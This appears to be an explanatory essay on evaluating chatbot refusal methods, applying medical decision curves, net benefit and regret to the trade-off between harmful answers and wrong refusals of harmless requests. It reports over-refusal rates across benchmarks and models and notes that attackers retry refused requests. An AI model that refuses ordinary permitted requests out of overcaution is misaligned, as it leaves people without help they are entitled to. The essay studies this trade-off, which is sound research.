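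How researchers obtained the conversations can also affect the rate. Yan and colleagues cite rates from the same moderation filter for two older collections. The rate was 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which recorded visitors to a demonstration site and a site for comparing models, and 6.05% for WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their conversations. People who publish a link to a chat have usually read it first, and few would publish one in which they planned a crime. The ShareChat and Knostic figures may therefore be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

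The contractor figure is the closest to a count of dangerous requests, though it covers only one kind of harm. Anthropic had a model screen every message the contractors sent over the eleven months. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not customers, and the screening model may have missed some cases, but the result suggests that outside deliberate tests, serious requests about biological weapons may be rarer than one in a million. At one in a million, a filter that wrongly refused 0.1% of harmless requests would make about 1,000 wrong refusals for each harmful request it could stop.

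A detector's errors also matter more when what it detects is rare. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, the method from the opening table would refuse 1.1% of all requests. Anyone who used its refusal rate to estimate how common harmful requests are would get eleven times the true figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

Other disclosures lack the totals needed to calculate how common harmful requests are. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, but it doesn't say how many accounts it had. The bans also cover breaches such as using Claude from an unsupported region. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from seven areas of harm, which show what attackers try but not how often. Outsiders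 can't supply the missing figures. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

A developer can estimate what share of requests are harmful by sampling its own logs and having people label the sample. Everyone else has to assume a range. For a general chatbot, a range of about 0.01% to 5% seems hard to narrow on present evidence. For a single severe harm, the range should extend much lower.

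### Which harmless requests

The over-refusal rate has a similar weakness, because it depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas gives these rates for three models:

| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 9.78% | 8.87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 4.22% | 2.80% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 1.56% | 0.62% |

Ranking the models by refusal rate gives exactly the opposite order on BOLD and OR-Bench. Airavata refuses far more of OR-Bench's dangerous-sounding prompts than either Llama model does, but the fewest of BOLD's Wikipedia-based prompts. The differences on both benchmarks are well outside the audit's confidence intervals, so chance does not explain them.

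The rates in the XSTest column are probably too low. Llama-3-8B's 4.22% can't be a share of the 250 safe prompts, but it matches 19 refusals out of 450. The other XSTest rates are also multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the denominator was all 450 prompts, including the unsafe ones. If so, and if all 19 refusals were of safe prompts, Llama-3-8B's rate would be 7.6%, which is still between its rates on the other two benchmarks.

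Suppose a service using Llama-3-8B receives a million harmless requests a day. Multiplying by the OR-Bench rate gives 111,200 wrong refusals, but that would be right only if all million requests were as suspicious-looking as OR-Bench's. A better estimate divides harmless traffic into strata, meaning groups of similar requests, and weights the rate in each stratum by its share of the traffic:

over-refusal rate = *w*₁ × *o*₁ + *w*₂ × *o*₂ + …

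where each *w* is a stratum's share of harmless requests and each *o* is the over-refusal rate within it. If 1% of the requests were borderline and the model refused 11.12% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it would make about 1,112 wrong refusals in the borderline stratum and 990 in the other, or roughly 2,100 a day. The 1% and 0.1% are assumptions, but the example shows that even a tiny error rate on everyday requests can matter as much as a large one on borderline requests. Benchmarks made only of borderline prompts leave that tiny rate unmeasured.

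Rough weights can also be enough to settle a comparison. If BOLD represented everyday requests and OR-Bench borderline ones, Llama-2-7B would have a lower overall rate than Llama-3-8B only if more than about 89% of harmless requests were borderline, which is not true of any ordinary service. BOLD's prompts all concern people, professions, politics or religion, so it represents everyday requests imperfectly, but a more varied sample would reverse the conclusion only if its results were quite different.

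Some developers already report results separately for requests at different levels of harmfulness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides test requests into four levels, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The Beam model complied with 87.7% of the clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of the harmless ones in a gray area. The combined rate for harmless requests, 81.5%, depends on the mix in the test, where gray-area requests seem to have made up over a third of the harmless ones. If they had made up 5%, with the same compliance rate in each group, the combined rate would have been 86.9%.

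Reweighting groups of requests cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample within a group. About half of the conversations in the Beam test were adversarial, and every conversation with more than one turn included a harmful request. A clearly harmless question may well get a more cautious response after an attempt to extract dangerous instructions than it would on its own. The 87.7% therefore probably understates how often Beam answers ordinary people. OpenAI similarly cautions that test scores for its GPT-Live voice models come from deliberately difficult prompts and are "not a guide to safety performance across all production traffic."

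An average refusal rate over all harmless traffic can also hide frequent refusals for a few users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards that target certain fields. Counting its refusals as failures lowered its overall score on one company's test suite only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its scores in the affected fields collapsed. The overall rate would be enough for the owner of a general chatbot, but a university chemistry department would need the rate for its own questions.

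### Attackers who adapt and retry

Prevalence and the harmful compliance rate can both change in response to the method a developer picks, because attackers reword refused requests, try again, share what works and move to whichever model is easiest. The calculation so far has treated prevalence as fixed. That is reasonable in medicine, where a tumor does not change its appearance because a hospital has bought a new scanner, but attackers do adapt, and this is the hardest objection to borrowing the medical approach.

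Retries alone can make the numbers badly misleading. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests at 0.1% prevalence, suppose the ten harmful requests come from ten attackers, who each reword their request until the model answers. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, so the ten attackers send about 200 harmful requests and receive about 190 refusals. All ten eventually get their answer, as they would have without the method. But counted by request, prevalence has risen to 2%, and the method now makes nearly twice as many right refusals as wrong ones.

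Few attackers have unlimited patience. If each gave up after three attempts, only about 14% would succeed, and the method would do a lot of good. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model might refuse every wording of a request, and an attacker might learn from each failure.

Evidence is mixed on whether models stay safe when users persist. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that under persistent pressure, safety declined as conversations grew longer, to as low as 15% at the greatest depth. First-turn behavior did not reliably predict later behavior, so a low harmful compliance rate on single prompts may be a poor guide to how a model handles a determined user. But OpenAI estimated that its latest models in October 2025 stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide, even though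 it had chosen conversations likely to cause failures. This was the company's own test on one subject, but it suggests that the decline isn't inevitable.

A reasonable reply is to keep the method of calculation but use several scenarios for prevalence, including one in which attackers retry many times, and report separate harmful compliance rates for ordinary and adversarial requests. Harmful requests are then divided into weighted strata, as harmless ones are. As an invented example, suppose method A refuses 99% of ordinary harmful requests and 50% of adversarial ones, while method B refuses 95% and 80%. A stops more harmful requests overall if fewer than about 12% of them are adversarial, and B stops more if the share is higher. A developer may not know the exact share but will often know whether it is above or below 12%.

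This reply helps most with careless or opportunistic misuse, where people ask once and give up, and much less with skilled attackers. An adversarial rate covers the attacks that testers knew about, and a new attack can make it obsolete in a day. Applying the same scenario to both methods can also be unfair to a method that discourages attackers, because the comparison leaves out the later drop in harmful requests. And if the scenarios have to range from almost no attackers to very many, the comparison may not show which method is better. For severe harms, the share of skilled attackers who succeed within a fixed time or number of attempts would be more useful than any rate per request.

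### Requests, sessions and users

In the retrying example, counting requests gives the opposite impression from counting attackers. The unit also matters in less extreme cases. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users in a week. On ShareChat, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 2.9% of user messages, but 6.8% of conversations contained at least one flagged user message. A company can therefore report a much higher or lower figure for the same traffic without changing what it counts as harmful.

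Over-refusal rates rise in the same way. If a model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, and each refusal is independent of the others, about 5% of five-request chats and about 87% of AI agent jobs with 200 requests will include a refusal. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objects on these grounds to Anthropic's statement that Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. A short chat session is nearly the same as a single request, but an agent's session may last eight hours.

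Harmful use can be counted by request, session or person, and the best unit depends on the purpose. Counting requests works for a chatbot that answers separate questions, where a wrong refusal loses the user one answer. Counting sessions is better for agents, because a refusal halfway through can waste the whole job, and for harms that no single message reveals. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Counting people makes sense when an attacker needs only one answer.

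A comparison can count each wrongly refused request and each person who obtains a harmful answer, provided both counts cover the same users over the same period. For example, it might report how many wrong refusals 100,000 users received in a week and how many of those users obtained a harmful answer. The exchange rate must then be the number of wrong refusals that, together, are judged as bad as one person obtaining a harmful answer. But multiplying a share of users by an error rate per request gives a number with no clear meaning.

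Counting people is also harder than counting requests, because companies see accounts. One person can open several accounts, as when a banned attacker returns under new names, and a family can share a single login.

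## Net benefit and decision curves applied to refusals

Standard measures of a medical test can show which of two tests is better without showing whether a doctor should use either. Nam, Kattan and colleagues (2011), in *Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators*, tried two risk calculators on 2,130 men who had a prostate biopsy at one of five centers. The biopsies found cancer in 867 men (40.7%). The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.67 for the Sunnybrook calculator and 0.61 for the PCPT calculator. The AUC measures discrimination, which is the chance that a man with cancer gets a higher predicted risk than a man without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

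Sunnybrook was the better of the two at ranking patients, but its predictions were somewhat miscalibrated. Vickers and colleagues (2023) point out that a doctor can't tell from these results whether the better ranking makes up for the miscalibration, or whether an AUC of 0.61 is high enough to be useful.

The decision curve showed that neither calculator improved on a biopsy for every man with a raised blood marker at any threshold that patients were likely to hold. Sunnybrook outperformed PCPT only at thresholds above 30%. Similarly, one chatbot safety method may clearly beat another and still be worse than no method at all, and reporting two error rates side by side will not show this.

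### The formula and its unit

Vickers and colleagues write the medical formula in their 2019 guide as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the test identifies, specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, and *w* is the odds at the threshold probability, *t* / (1 − *t*). For refusals, sensitivity becomes the share of harmful requests that get no harmful answer and 1 − specificity becomes the over-refusal rate, which gives the formula used earlier to show the effect of prevalence:

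net benefit = prevalence × (1 − harmful compliance rate) − (1 − prevalence) × over-refusal rate × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Suppose Qwen-2.5-7B receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the model gave harmful answers to 0.16% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts. At that rate, it would prevent 99.84 of the 100 possible harmful answers, which is the first term. It also refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts, which would mean 79.2 wrong refusals among the other 9,900 requests. At a threshold of 1%, 99 wrong refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, so the second term is 79.2/99, or 0.8 of a harmful answer. Subtracting it leaves 99.04 per 10,000 requests, or a net benefit of about 0.0099 per request.

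Net benefit is measured in harmful answers prevented. Qwen's net benefit of 0.0099 equals that of a hypothetical method that prevents 99 harmful answers in every 10,000 requests and never refuses a harmless one. Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who spends €1 million in France and sells the wine for $1.5 million in the United States. At $1.25 to the euro, the net profit is $250,000. Other combinations of spending and income could produce the same profit, just as different pairs of error rates can produce the same net benefit.

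A perfect method would prevent every harmful answer without any wrong refusals, so its net benefit would equal the prevalence of harmful requests. The maximum score in this example is therefore 0.01. Scores are small when harmful requests are rare, but Qwen's is 99% of the maximum.

Refusing nothing scores zero because it prevents no harmful answers and causes no wrong refusals. This assumes that every harmful request would otherwise get a harmful answer, which is probably too pessimistic. A model that never refuses may correct a false premise or lack the information needed to help. If only half of the harmful requests would get a harmful answer without the method, the method can prevent at most that half, and its score falls by half the prevalence, or 0.005 in this example. Every other method loses the same amount, as does refusing everything, so their order stays the same and only the comparison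 with refusing nothing changes. Falcon3-7B beats refusing nothing at thresholds up to 9.6% under the first assumption, but only up to 5.1% under the second.

### Falcon, Qwen and DeepSeek compared

Al Hasan and Biswas publish error rates but not net benefits. The table below applies the formula to their OR-Bench rates, with an assumed prevalence of 1%, and gives the results per 10,000 requests.

| Threshold probability | Refuse nothing | Refuse everything | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Falcon3-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
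|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 99.0 | 70.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90.1 | 70.3 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 70.0 | 90.5 | 99.0 |
| 10% | 0 | −1,000 | 67.4 | −4.2 | 91.0 |
| 50% | 0 | −9,800 | 44.6 | −837.5 | 20.6 |

At a threshold of 1%, the net benefits per request are about 0.0099 for Qwen, 0.0091 for Falcon and 0.0070 for DeepSeek. Refusing everything has a net benefit of exactly zero at this threshold because the threshold equals the prevalence of harmful requests, which is one in a hundred. Refusing everything therefore produces 99 wrong refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, and someone with a 1% threshold considers 99 wrong refusals as bad as one harmful answer.

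The threshold at which two models have equal net benefit depends on the ratio of the additional wrong refusals that one makes to the additional harmful answers that it prevents. For Falcon and Qwen, this ratio is the exchange rate of about 5,400 found earlier, so Falcon is better only for someone whose threshold is below about 0.019%. Per 10,000 requests, Qwen makes about 53 more wrong refusals than DeepSeek and prevents 29.55 more harmful answers, a ratio of 1.8. DeepSeek is therefore better only for someone whose threshold is above about 36%.

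Qwen is the better choice for anyone whose threshold lies between 0.019% and 36%. That range covers most of the thresholds a developer is likely to have for fraud, theft or hacking. Someone worried about biological weapons could well have a threshold below 0.019%, where Falcon has the advantage, but that advantage rests on a single harmful answer, which is too little evidence for the decision.

The larger Qwen-2.5-32B does at least as well as all three models on both error rates, so its net benefit is at least as high as theirs at every threshold and prevalence. Readers don't need a decision curve to choose between two methods when one dominates the other in this way.

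### The same models at 50% prevalence

A researcher who calculates net benefit directly from a balanced test set is assuming that half of all requests are harmful. For these three models, that moves every crossing point by a large amount:

| Comparison | At 1% prevalence | At 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon beats Qwen | below 0.019% | below 1.8% |
| DeepSeek beats Qwen | above 36% | above 98% |
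| Falcon beats refusing nothing | below 9.6% | below 91% |
| DeepSeek beats refusing everything | above 0.30% | above 23% |

A developer with a 1% threshold should choose Qwen at 1% prevalence but Falcon at 50%. The net benefits at 50% are 0.4995 for Falcon, 0.4992 for Qwen, 0.4949 for refusing everything and 0.3514 for DeepSeek. The models' error rates are the same at both prevalences, but at 50% there are 99 times as many harmful requests for each harmless one, so Falcon correctly refuses 99 times as many additional harmful requests for each additional wrong refusal. A developer who expected 1% of requests to be harmful but used the curve from a balanced test set would pick Falcon, which makes over ten times as many wrong refusals as Qwen.

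*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that work as content moderators, reports the same kind of reversal. It ranks the moderators by expected cost,

*R* = (1 − *π*) × FA + *π* × *λ* × Miss

where *π* is the prevalence, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and *λ* is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. This *λ* is the exchange rate under another name. Dividing *R* by *λ* and subtracting the result from *π* gives net benefit, so the two measures always rank moderators in the same order. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost across most of the combinations that *Safety-Flag* covers. OLMo-2-7B was cheapest when at most 5% of content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B only when harmful content was both common and costly to miss.

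### Drawing and reading the curve

A decision curve plots net benefit on the vertical axis against threshold probability on the horizontal one. Vickers and colleagues set out the steps for a medical model in their 2008 paper. The researcher picks a threshold, counts every patient whose predicted risk reaches it as positive, works out the net benefit from the true and false positives, and then repeats this for other thresholds. With a chatbot that simply refuses or answers, nothing needs recounting, because its error rates are the same at every threshold. Two error rates and a prevalence are enough to draw the whole line:

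1. Choose a prevalence. If it is uncertain, make a separate plot for each plausible value.
2. Choose a range of thresholds that people could reasonably hold, before looking at any results.
3. Calculate each method's net benefit at thresholds across that range, and join the points.
4. Add the default strategies. Refusing nothing is a flat line at zero. Refusing everything is prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

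The reader then looks for the highest line within the range. If one method's line is highest throughout, people with different thresholds can agree on that method. If two lines cross inside the range, the choice depends on which side of the crossing the developer's threshold is on.

Each method's line starts at the left near prevalence × (1 − harmful compliance rate) and falls towards the right, slowly at first and then steeply. The line starts higher if the method prevents more harmful answers and falls faster if it refuses more harmless requests. DeepSeek's line starts low and stays almost level, while Falcon's starts at the top and drops below zero before the threshold reaches 10%. Two such lines can cross only once, so a single threshold is enough to describe the choice between any two methods.

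Medical decision curves usually use a linear scale for the threshold. The 2008 paper, for instance, plots prostate biopsy for thresholds from 10% to 40%. Thresholds for refusing may run from 0.01% to 25%, and on a linear scale the point where the Falcon and Qwen curves cross would be too close to the left edge to see. A logarithmic scale keeps it visible. Cutting off the vertical axis a little below zero also helps, because the line for refusing everything falls to −0.1 by a threshold of 10%, and showing all of it would squash the other lines together at the top.

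Many safety methods have several settings, each with its own pair of error rates and therefore its own line. A developer who can choose among them can use whichever setting has the highest line at a given threshold. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, call the medical version of the top edge formed by these lines the upper envelope, and recommend plotting it to show the most that a model could achieve with better calibration. They also warn that the matching cost curve is likely to be optimistic because it assumes the best cut-off every time. Similarly, if a developer uses one set of test prompts to pick the best refusal setting for each threshold, some of the apparent advantage will come from luck with those prompts.

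### Testing a method against the defaults

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to check a method against both default strategies. A medical model beats treating nobody when the share of flagged patients who have the disease is above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody when the share of unflagged patients who have the disease is below it.

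This explains the result for the prostate calculators. Four in ten of the men had cancer. To improve on a biopsy for everyone at a threshold of, say, 20%, a calculator had to identify a group of men of whom fewer than 20% had cancer, and neither did. Vickers and colleagues' 2019 guide attributes the failure to a model that underestimated risk, which would have put too many men with cancer in the group spared a biopsy.

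At 1% prevalence, Falcon prevents 100 harmful answers per 10,000 requests and wrongly refuses 937.5 harmless requests. Harmful requests make up 9.6% of its refusals, so Falcon is worse than refusing nothing for anyone with a threshold above 9.6%. DeepSeek answers nearly all requests, and about 30 of its answers, or 0.30%, are harmful. For anyone with a threshold below 0.30%, DeepSeek is worse than refusing everything.

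The first check is particularly useful to a developer that does not know the prevalence of harmful requests. The developer can have people label a random sample of the requests its model refused, then compare the harmful share with its threshold. If 4% of the refused requests were harmful and the threshold is 10%, the refusals do more damage than good, however common harmful requests are among all requests. This again assumes that the model would otherwise have given a harmful answer to each harmful request it refused. The second check needs a much larger sample, because harmful answers should be rare among the requests that a model answers.

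A general chatbot can't refuse everything, but a developer could decide to refuse all questions on a single subject, such as making viruses more infectious, including those from honest researchers. Prevalence within such a subject may also be far higher than 1%. At 50% prevalence, refusing everything has a higher net benefit than DeepSeek at thresholds below 23%, so omitting the refuse-everything line from the plot would make DeepSeek look useful at those thresholds when it is not.

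When a model is already in service, the default strategies matter less, and Hoessly notes that the comparison should then be with the model in use. This is usually the relevant comparison for safety methods, because most of them change an existing model. For example, Röttger and colleagues added a guardrail system prompt to Mistral. If 1% of requests are harmful and the error rates are those from XSTest, adding the prompt would prevent about 60 harmful answers per 10,000 requests and cause about 871 more wrong refusals. That is roughly 14 wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented, so the prompt is worth adding for someone with a threshold below about 6.5%. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the threshold would have to be below about 0.7%.

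The guardrail prompt looked like an obvious improvement on the two error rates alone. It might still be one, because XSTest's safe prompts resemble dangerous ones and would be refused far more often than ordinary requests. But a developer with a 10% threshold would need to show that before switching the guardrail prompt on.

### Restating a difference as wrong refusals avoided

A difference of 0.0009 in net benefit means little to most people, but multiplying it by the exchange rate converts it to wrong refusals avoided. In a medical example from Vickers and colleagues' 2023 paper, a prediction model has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for giving everyone a biopsy. The difference is 0.01 and the exchange rate is 9, so using the model is like sparing 9 men in every 100 a biopsy without missing any additional cancers.

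For refusals,

wrong refusals avoided per 10,000 requests = difference in net benefit × (1 − *t*) / *t* × 10,000

At 1% prevalence and a 1% threshold, Qwen's net benefit is 0.000851 higher than Falcon's. At this threshold, one harmful answer counts as much as 99 wrong refusals, so multiplying the difference by 99 and by 10,000 gives about 842. Choosing Qwen is therefore equivalent to avoiding 842 wrong refusals per 10,000 requests with no increase in harmful answers. The raw counts give the same result, since Qwen makes 858 fewer wrong refusals and its 0.16 extra harmful answers offset 16 of them.

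The same difference also equals 8.5 harmful answers prevented per 10,000 requests, which sounds much less impressive. Rousson and Zumbrunn warn that a change of unit can alter a doctor's judgment in this way, although it never alters which test is better. In their example, half the population has a disease, and one test is right for 90% of both the sick and the healthy, while another is right for 99% of both. At a threshold of 10%, the better test's advantage equals 5 additional cases found per 100 people, or 45 unnecessary treatments avoided per 100. They propose adding the two versions into an "overall net benefit" with a maximum of 1, though they concede that the sum can be hard to interpret. Reporting both numbers separately seems simpler.

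In principle, even a small advantage in net benefit is worth having, because net benefit already includes both kinds of error. But it does not include the cost of running the method. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest in their 2019 guide asking how many patients researchers would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit.

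At 1% prevalence and a 1% threshold, the net benefit of Qwen-2.5-32B is 0.000079 higher than that of Qwen-2.5-7B, which is equivalent to avoiding about 78 wrong refusals per 10,000 requests. But the larger model costs more to run. If safety were the only reason to pay for it, it would be worth choosing only if the developer were willing to run it on at least about 12,700 requests (1/0.000079) to prevent one harmful answer. A developer would probably accept that for questions about explosives but might not for questions about burglary.

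### Common misreadings

Vickers and colleagues describe a frequent and fundamental error in which researchers see that a model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40%, and conclude that patients should be treated once their risk passes 30% or 40%. The threshold has to come from a judgment about harms, and the curve only shows which method does best at that threshold. A company that already used Falcon could make the same mistake if it saw that Falcon leads below 0.019% and then declared harmful answers 5,400 times as bad as wrong refusals. Hoessly adds that net benefit becomes arbitrary whenever the threshold has no connection to real harms and benefits.

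Comparing net benefits at different thresholds is also a mistake. Qwen's net benefit per 10,000 requests falls from 99.0 at a threshold of 1% to 20.6 at 50%, even though its errors are the same, because wrong refusals count more heavily at the higher threshold. Millard and colleagues show that net benefits at different thresholds are comparable only under special assumptions. Scores from studies with different prevalences are not comparable either, because prevalence sets the maximum. Qwen's net benefit per request is 0.0099 at 1% prevalence and 0.4992 at 50%.

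Comparing the areas under two curves combines these problems, and the result depends mostly on the highest threshold plotted. At a prevalence of 1%, Qwen has a larger area than DeepSeek for thresholds from 0 to 50%. If the plot extends to 90%, DeepSeek has the larger area, although Qwen is still better at every threshold below 36%. High thresholds have this much influence because the weight on refused harmless requests, *t* / (1 − *t*), grows without limit as the threshold *t* approaches 100%. Over the full range, any method that refuses even one harmless request has an infinitely negative area.

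### Regret and averages over a range of thresholds

Someone who cannot settle on one threshold might still want a single score for a range of them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, provide one by replacing net benefit with expected regret, which measures how much worse a method does than one that makes no errors. For refusals, this is

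regret = (1 − *t*) × prevalence × harmful compliance rate + *t* × (1 − prevalence) × over-refusal rate

They prove that net benefit equals prevalence − regret / (1 − *t*). For Qwen at 1% prevalence and a 1% threshold, regret is 0.000095. Dividing regret by 0.99 and subtracting the result from 0.01 gives a net benefit of 0.0099, as before. At any one threshold, the method with the lowest regret therefore has the highest net benefit.

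Regret is useful for averaging because a method's average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 100% equals its Brier score, apart from a constant factor. The Brier score, a long-established measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argued in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that this average can favor the wrong test. They imagined a condition that affects 20% of patients. It is fatal unless doctors find it early, but a mild treatment easily cures it. One test catches 95% of cases but clears only 50% of healthy people. The other catches 50% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people.

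| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at a 5% threshold (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Test that catches 95% of cases | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Test that catches 50% of cases | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 |

The first test is clearly better, because a missed case is fatal and the treatment is mild. Yet the second test has the better Brier score, even though it misses half the cases. Treating everyone has the worst Brier score, although it would be a sensible policy for such a disease. Assel and colleagues concluded that the Brier score does not measure clinical value and recommended net benefit instead.

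The Brier score has the same problem for refusals. When 1% of requests are harmful, DeepSeek has a better Brier score (0.0055) than Qwen (0.0079), even though DeepSeek gives harmful answers to nearly 30% of harmful requests.

Flores and colleagues accept the point about implausible thresholds but still average across thresholds. Their bounded scores average regret only between a lower and an upper threshold that the user considers reasonable. When they reran the examples from Assel and colleagues, the bounded Brier score ranked the tests and models much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did.

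They also show that bounding the range of thresholds can change which model scores best. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposals from 1.66% to 3%. One of the four prediction models compared had been tuned for a threshold of 2%. It had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three) but the best score within the disputed range.

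For chatbots with fixed error rates, though, the averaging adds very little. Their regret plotted against the threshold is a straight line, so its average height over an interval is its height at the midpoint. A bounded Brier score for thresholds from 5% to 25% is therefore equivalent to a comparison at 15%. DeepSeek did better on the ordinary Brier score because that score covers thresholds from 0 to 100%, and at the midpoint of 50% a wrong refusal is as bad as a harmful answer.

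The midpoint also depends on the scale. Flores and colleagues offer a second bounded score, based on log loss, that spreads its weight evenly over the log odds and so gives low thresholds more influence. For a range from 0.01% to 1%, the first score is equivalent to a comparison at about 0.5% and the second to one at about 0.2%. At a prevalence of 15%, Falcon beats Qwen below 0.32%, so Qwen would do better on the first score and Falcon on the second. Reporting only the average hides this choice of scale, whereas a decision curve would show that the two models cross at 0.32%.

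Bounded scores are more useful for a filter that gives each request a probability of being harmful. Such a filter can refuse different requests at different thresholds, so its regret is no longer a straight line. Its average regret reflects how well calibrated its probabilities are across the whole range.

Flores and colleagues prefer averaging regret to averaging net benefit because net benefit gives a prevented harm the same value at every threshold. They object that patients who agree about the value of survival may disagree about the burden of treatment, and that this burden also falls on the patients who need the treatment. Regret allows for this, but only if the treatment is equally burdensome whether or not the patient is ill, which they list as a limitation. That assumption is reasonable for a biopsy, which is painful either way. It fits refusals less well, because turning away a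 fraudster imposes no burden that most people would want to count.

The two averages are close at the thresholds that matter for most refusals. For thresholds between 5% and 25%, a wrong refusal counts as 0.18 of a harmful answer in average net benefit, and almost exactly the same in average regret.

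## What single scores assume about the two errors

Researchers who compare safety methods rarely state a threshold probability. Many instead report a single score, such as accuracy or F1. Every such score has an exchange rate between the two errors built into it, whether or not anyone chose it. The rate is the number of additional wrong refusals that would cancel the improvement in the score from preventing one more harmful answer.

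The table does this for five kinds of score. *S* is the share of harmful requests that get no harmful answer, and *U* is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The exchange rates for the harmonic mean and F1 depend on the model, so those two rows use DeepSeek-R1-7B's OR-Bench results.

| Score | How it is calculated | Exchange rate if half of requests are harmful | Exchange rate if 1% are harmful |
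|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all requests handled correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy, Youden index | (*S* + *U*) / 2, and *S* + *U* − 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Harmonic mean | 2*SU* / (*S* + *U*) | 2.0 | 199 |
| F1 | See below | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Recall | *S* alone | No limit | No limit |

### Accuracy

Accuracy counts every error once, so one harmful answer is as bad as one wrong refusal. In terms of the two error rates,

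accuracy = 1 − prevalence × harmful compliance rate − (1 − prevalence) × over-refusal rate

At a threshold of 50%, net benefit equals accuracy minus the share of requests that are harmless. That share is the same for every method, so accuracy ranks methods in the same order as net benefit at 50%. Flores and colleagues make the same point in terms of regret. They object to maximizing accuracy because a judge who did so would treat a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release.

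On OR-Bench, which has 655 harmful prompts and 80,359 harmless ones, accuracy ranks DeepSeek-R1-7B above Qwen-2.5-7B, even though DeepSeek gave harmful answers to three in ten harmful prompts. DeepSeek gave about 195 harmful answers and 209 wrong refusals, for an accuracy of 99.50%. Qwen gave about one harmful answer and 643 wrong refusals, for 99.21%. A model that refused nothing and gave a harmful answer to every harmful prompt would score 99.19%, almost the same as Qwen.

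Accuracy is nevertheless the most common measure in much of machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the measures used in papers with a yes-or-no classifier. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of those papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 33.6% used accuracy and 78.8% used AUC.

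The survey covers classifiers of all kinds, so it does not show how common accuracy is as a measure in research on refusals. The team checked only a few papers by hand. They found the counts of accuracy and AUC reliable, but counting precision and recall sometimes required judgment. The model had to look for net benefit, but the names it could enter in its summary did not include it, so the survey is a poor guide to how often researchers use that measure.

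AUC, which the health researchers prefer, has the same problem. If a filter's scores are calibrated, AUC averages regret over many thresholds, and the weight on each threshold depends on how often the filter gives that score. Flores and colleagues credit this result to the statistician David Hand, who objected that the assumed seriousness of a missed cancer then depends on the model. A chatbot that only refuses or answers has a single operating point, so AUC reduces to balanced accuracy.

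### Balanced accuracy and the Youden index

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a method handles correctly. The Youden index, which W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, is the same measure on a different scale:

*J* = 1 − harmful compliance rate − over-refusal rate

Both have an advantage over accuracy, because adding more harmless prompts of the same kind to the test does not change them. Refusing everything and refusing nothing both give a *J* of zero, so neither strategy can score well.

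The exchange rate comes from the formula for net benefit. When the threshold equals the prevalence, the weight on wrong refusals, *t* / (1 − *t*), cancels the factor (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, which leaves

net benefit = prevalence × *J*

Qwen-2.5-7B has a *J* of 0.9904, and multiplying by a prevalence of 1% gives the net benefit of 0.0099 found earlier for a 1% threshold. Ranking by *J* is therefore right for someone whose threshold equals the prevalence. For that person, one harmful answer is as bad as one wrong refusal in a balanced test, 99 when 1% of requests are harmful, and 999 when 0.1% are. This link between *J* and prevalence also explains why the cut-off that maximized the Youden index in the Framingham heart data, 0.306, was so close to the 30% of participants who had died.

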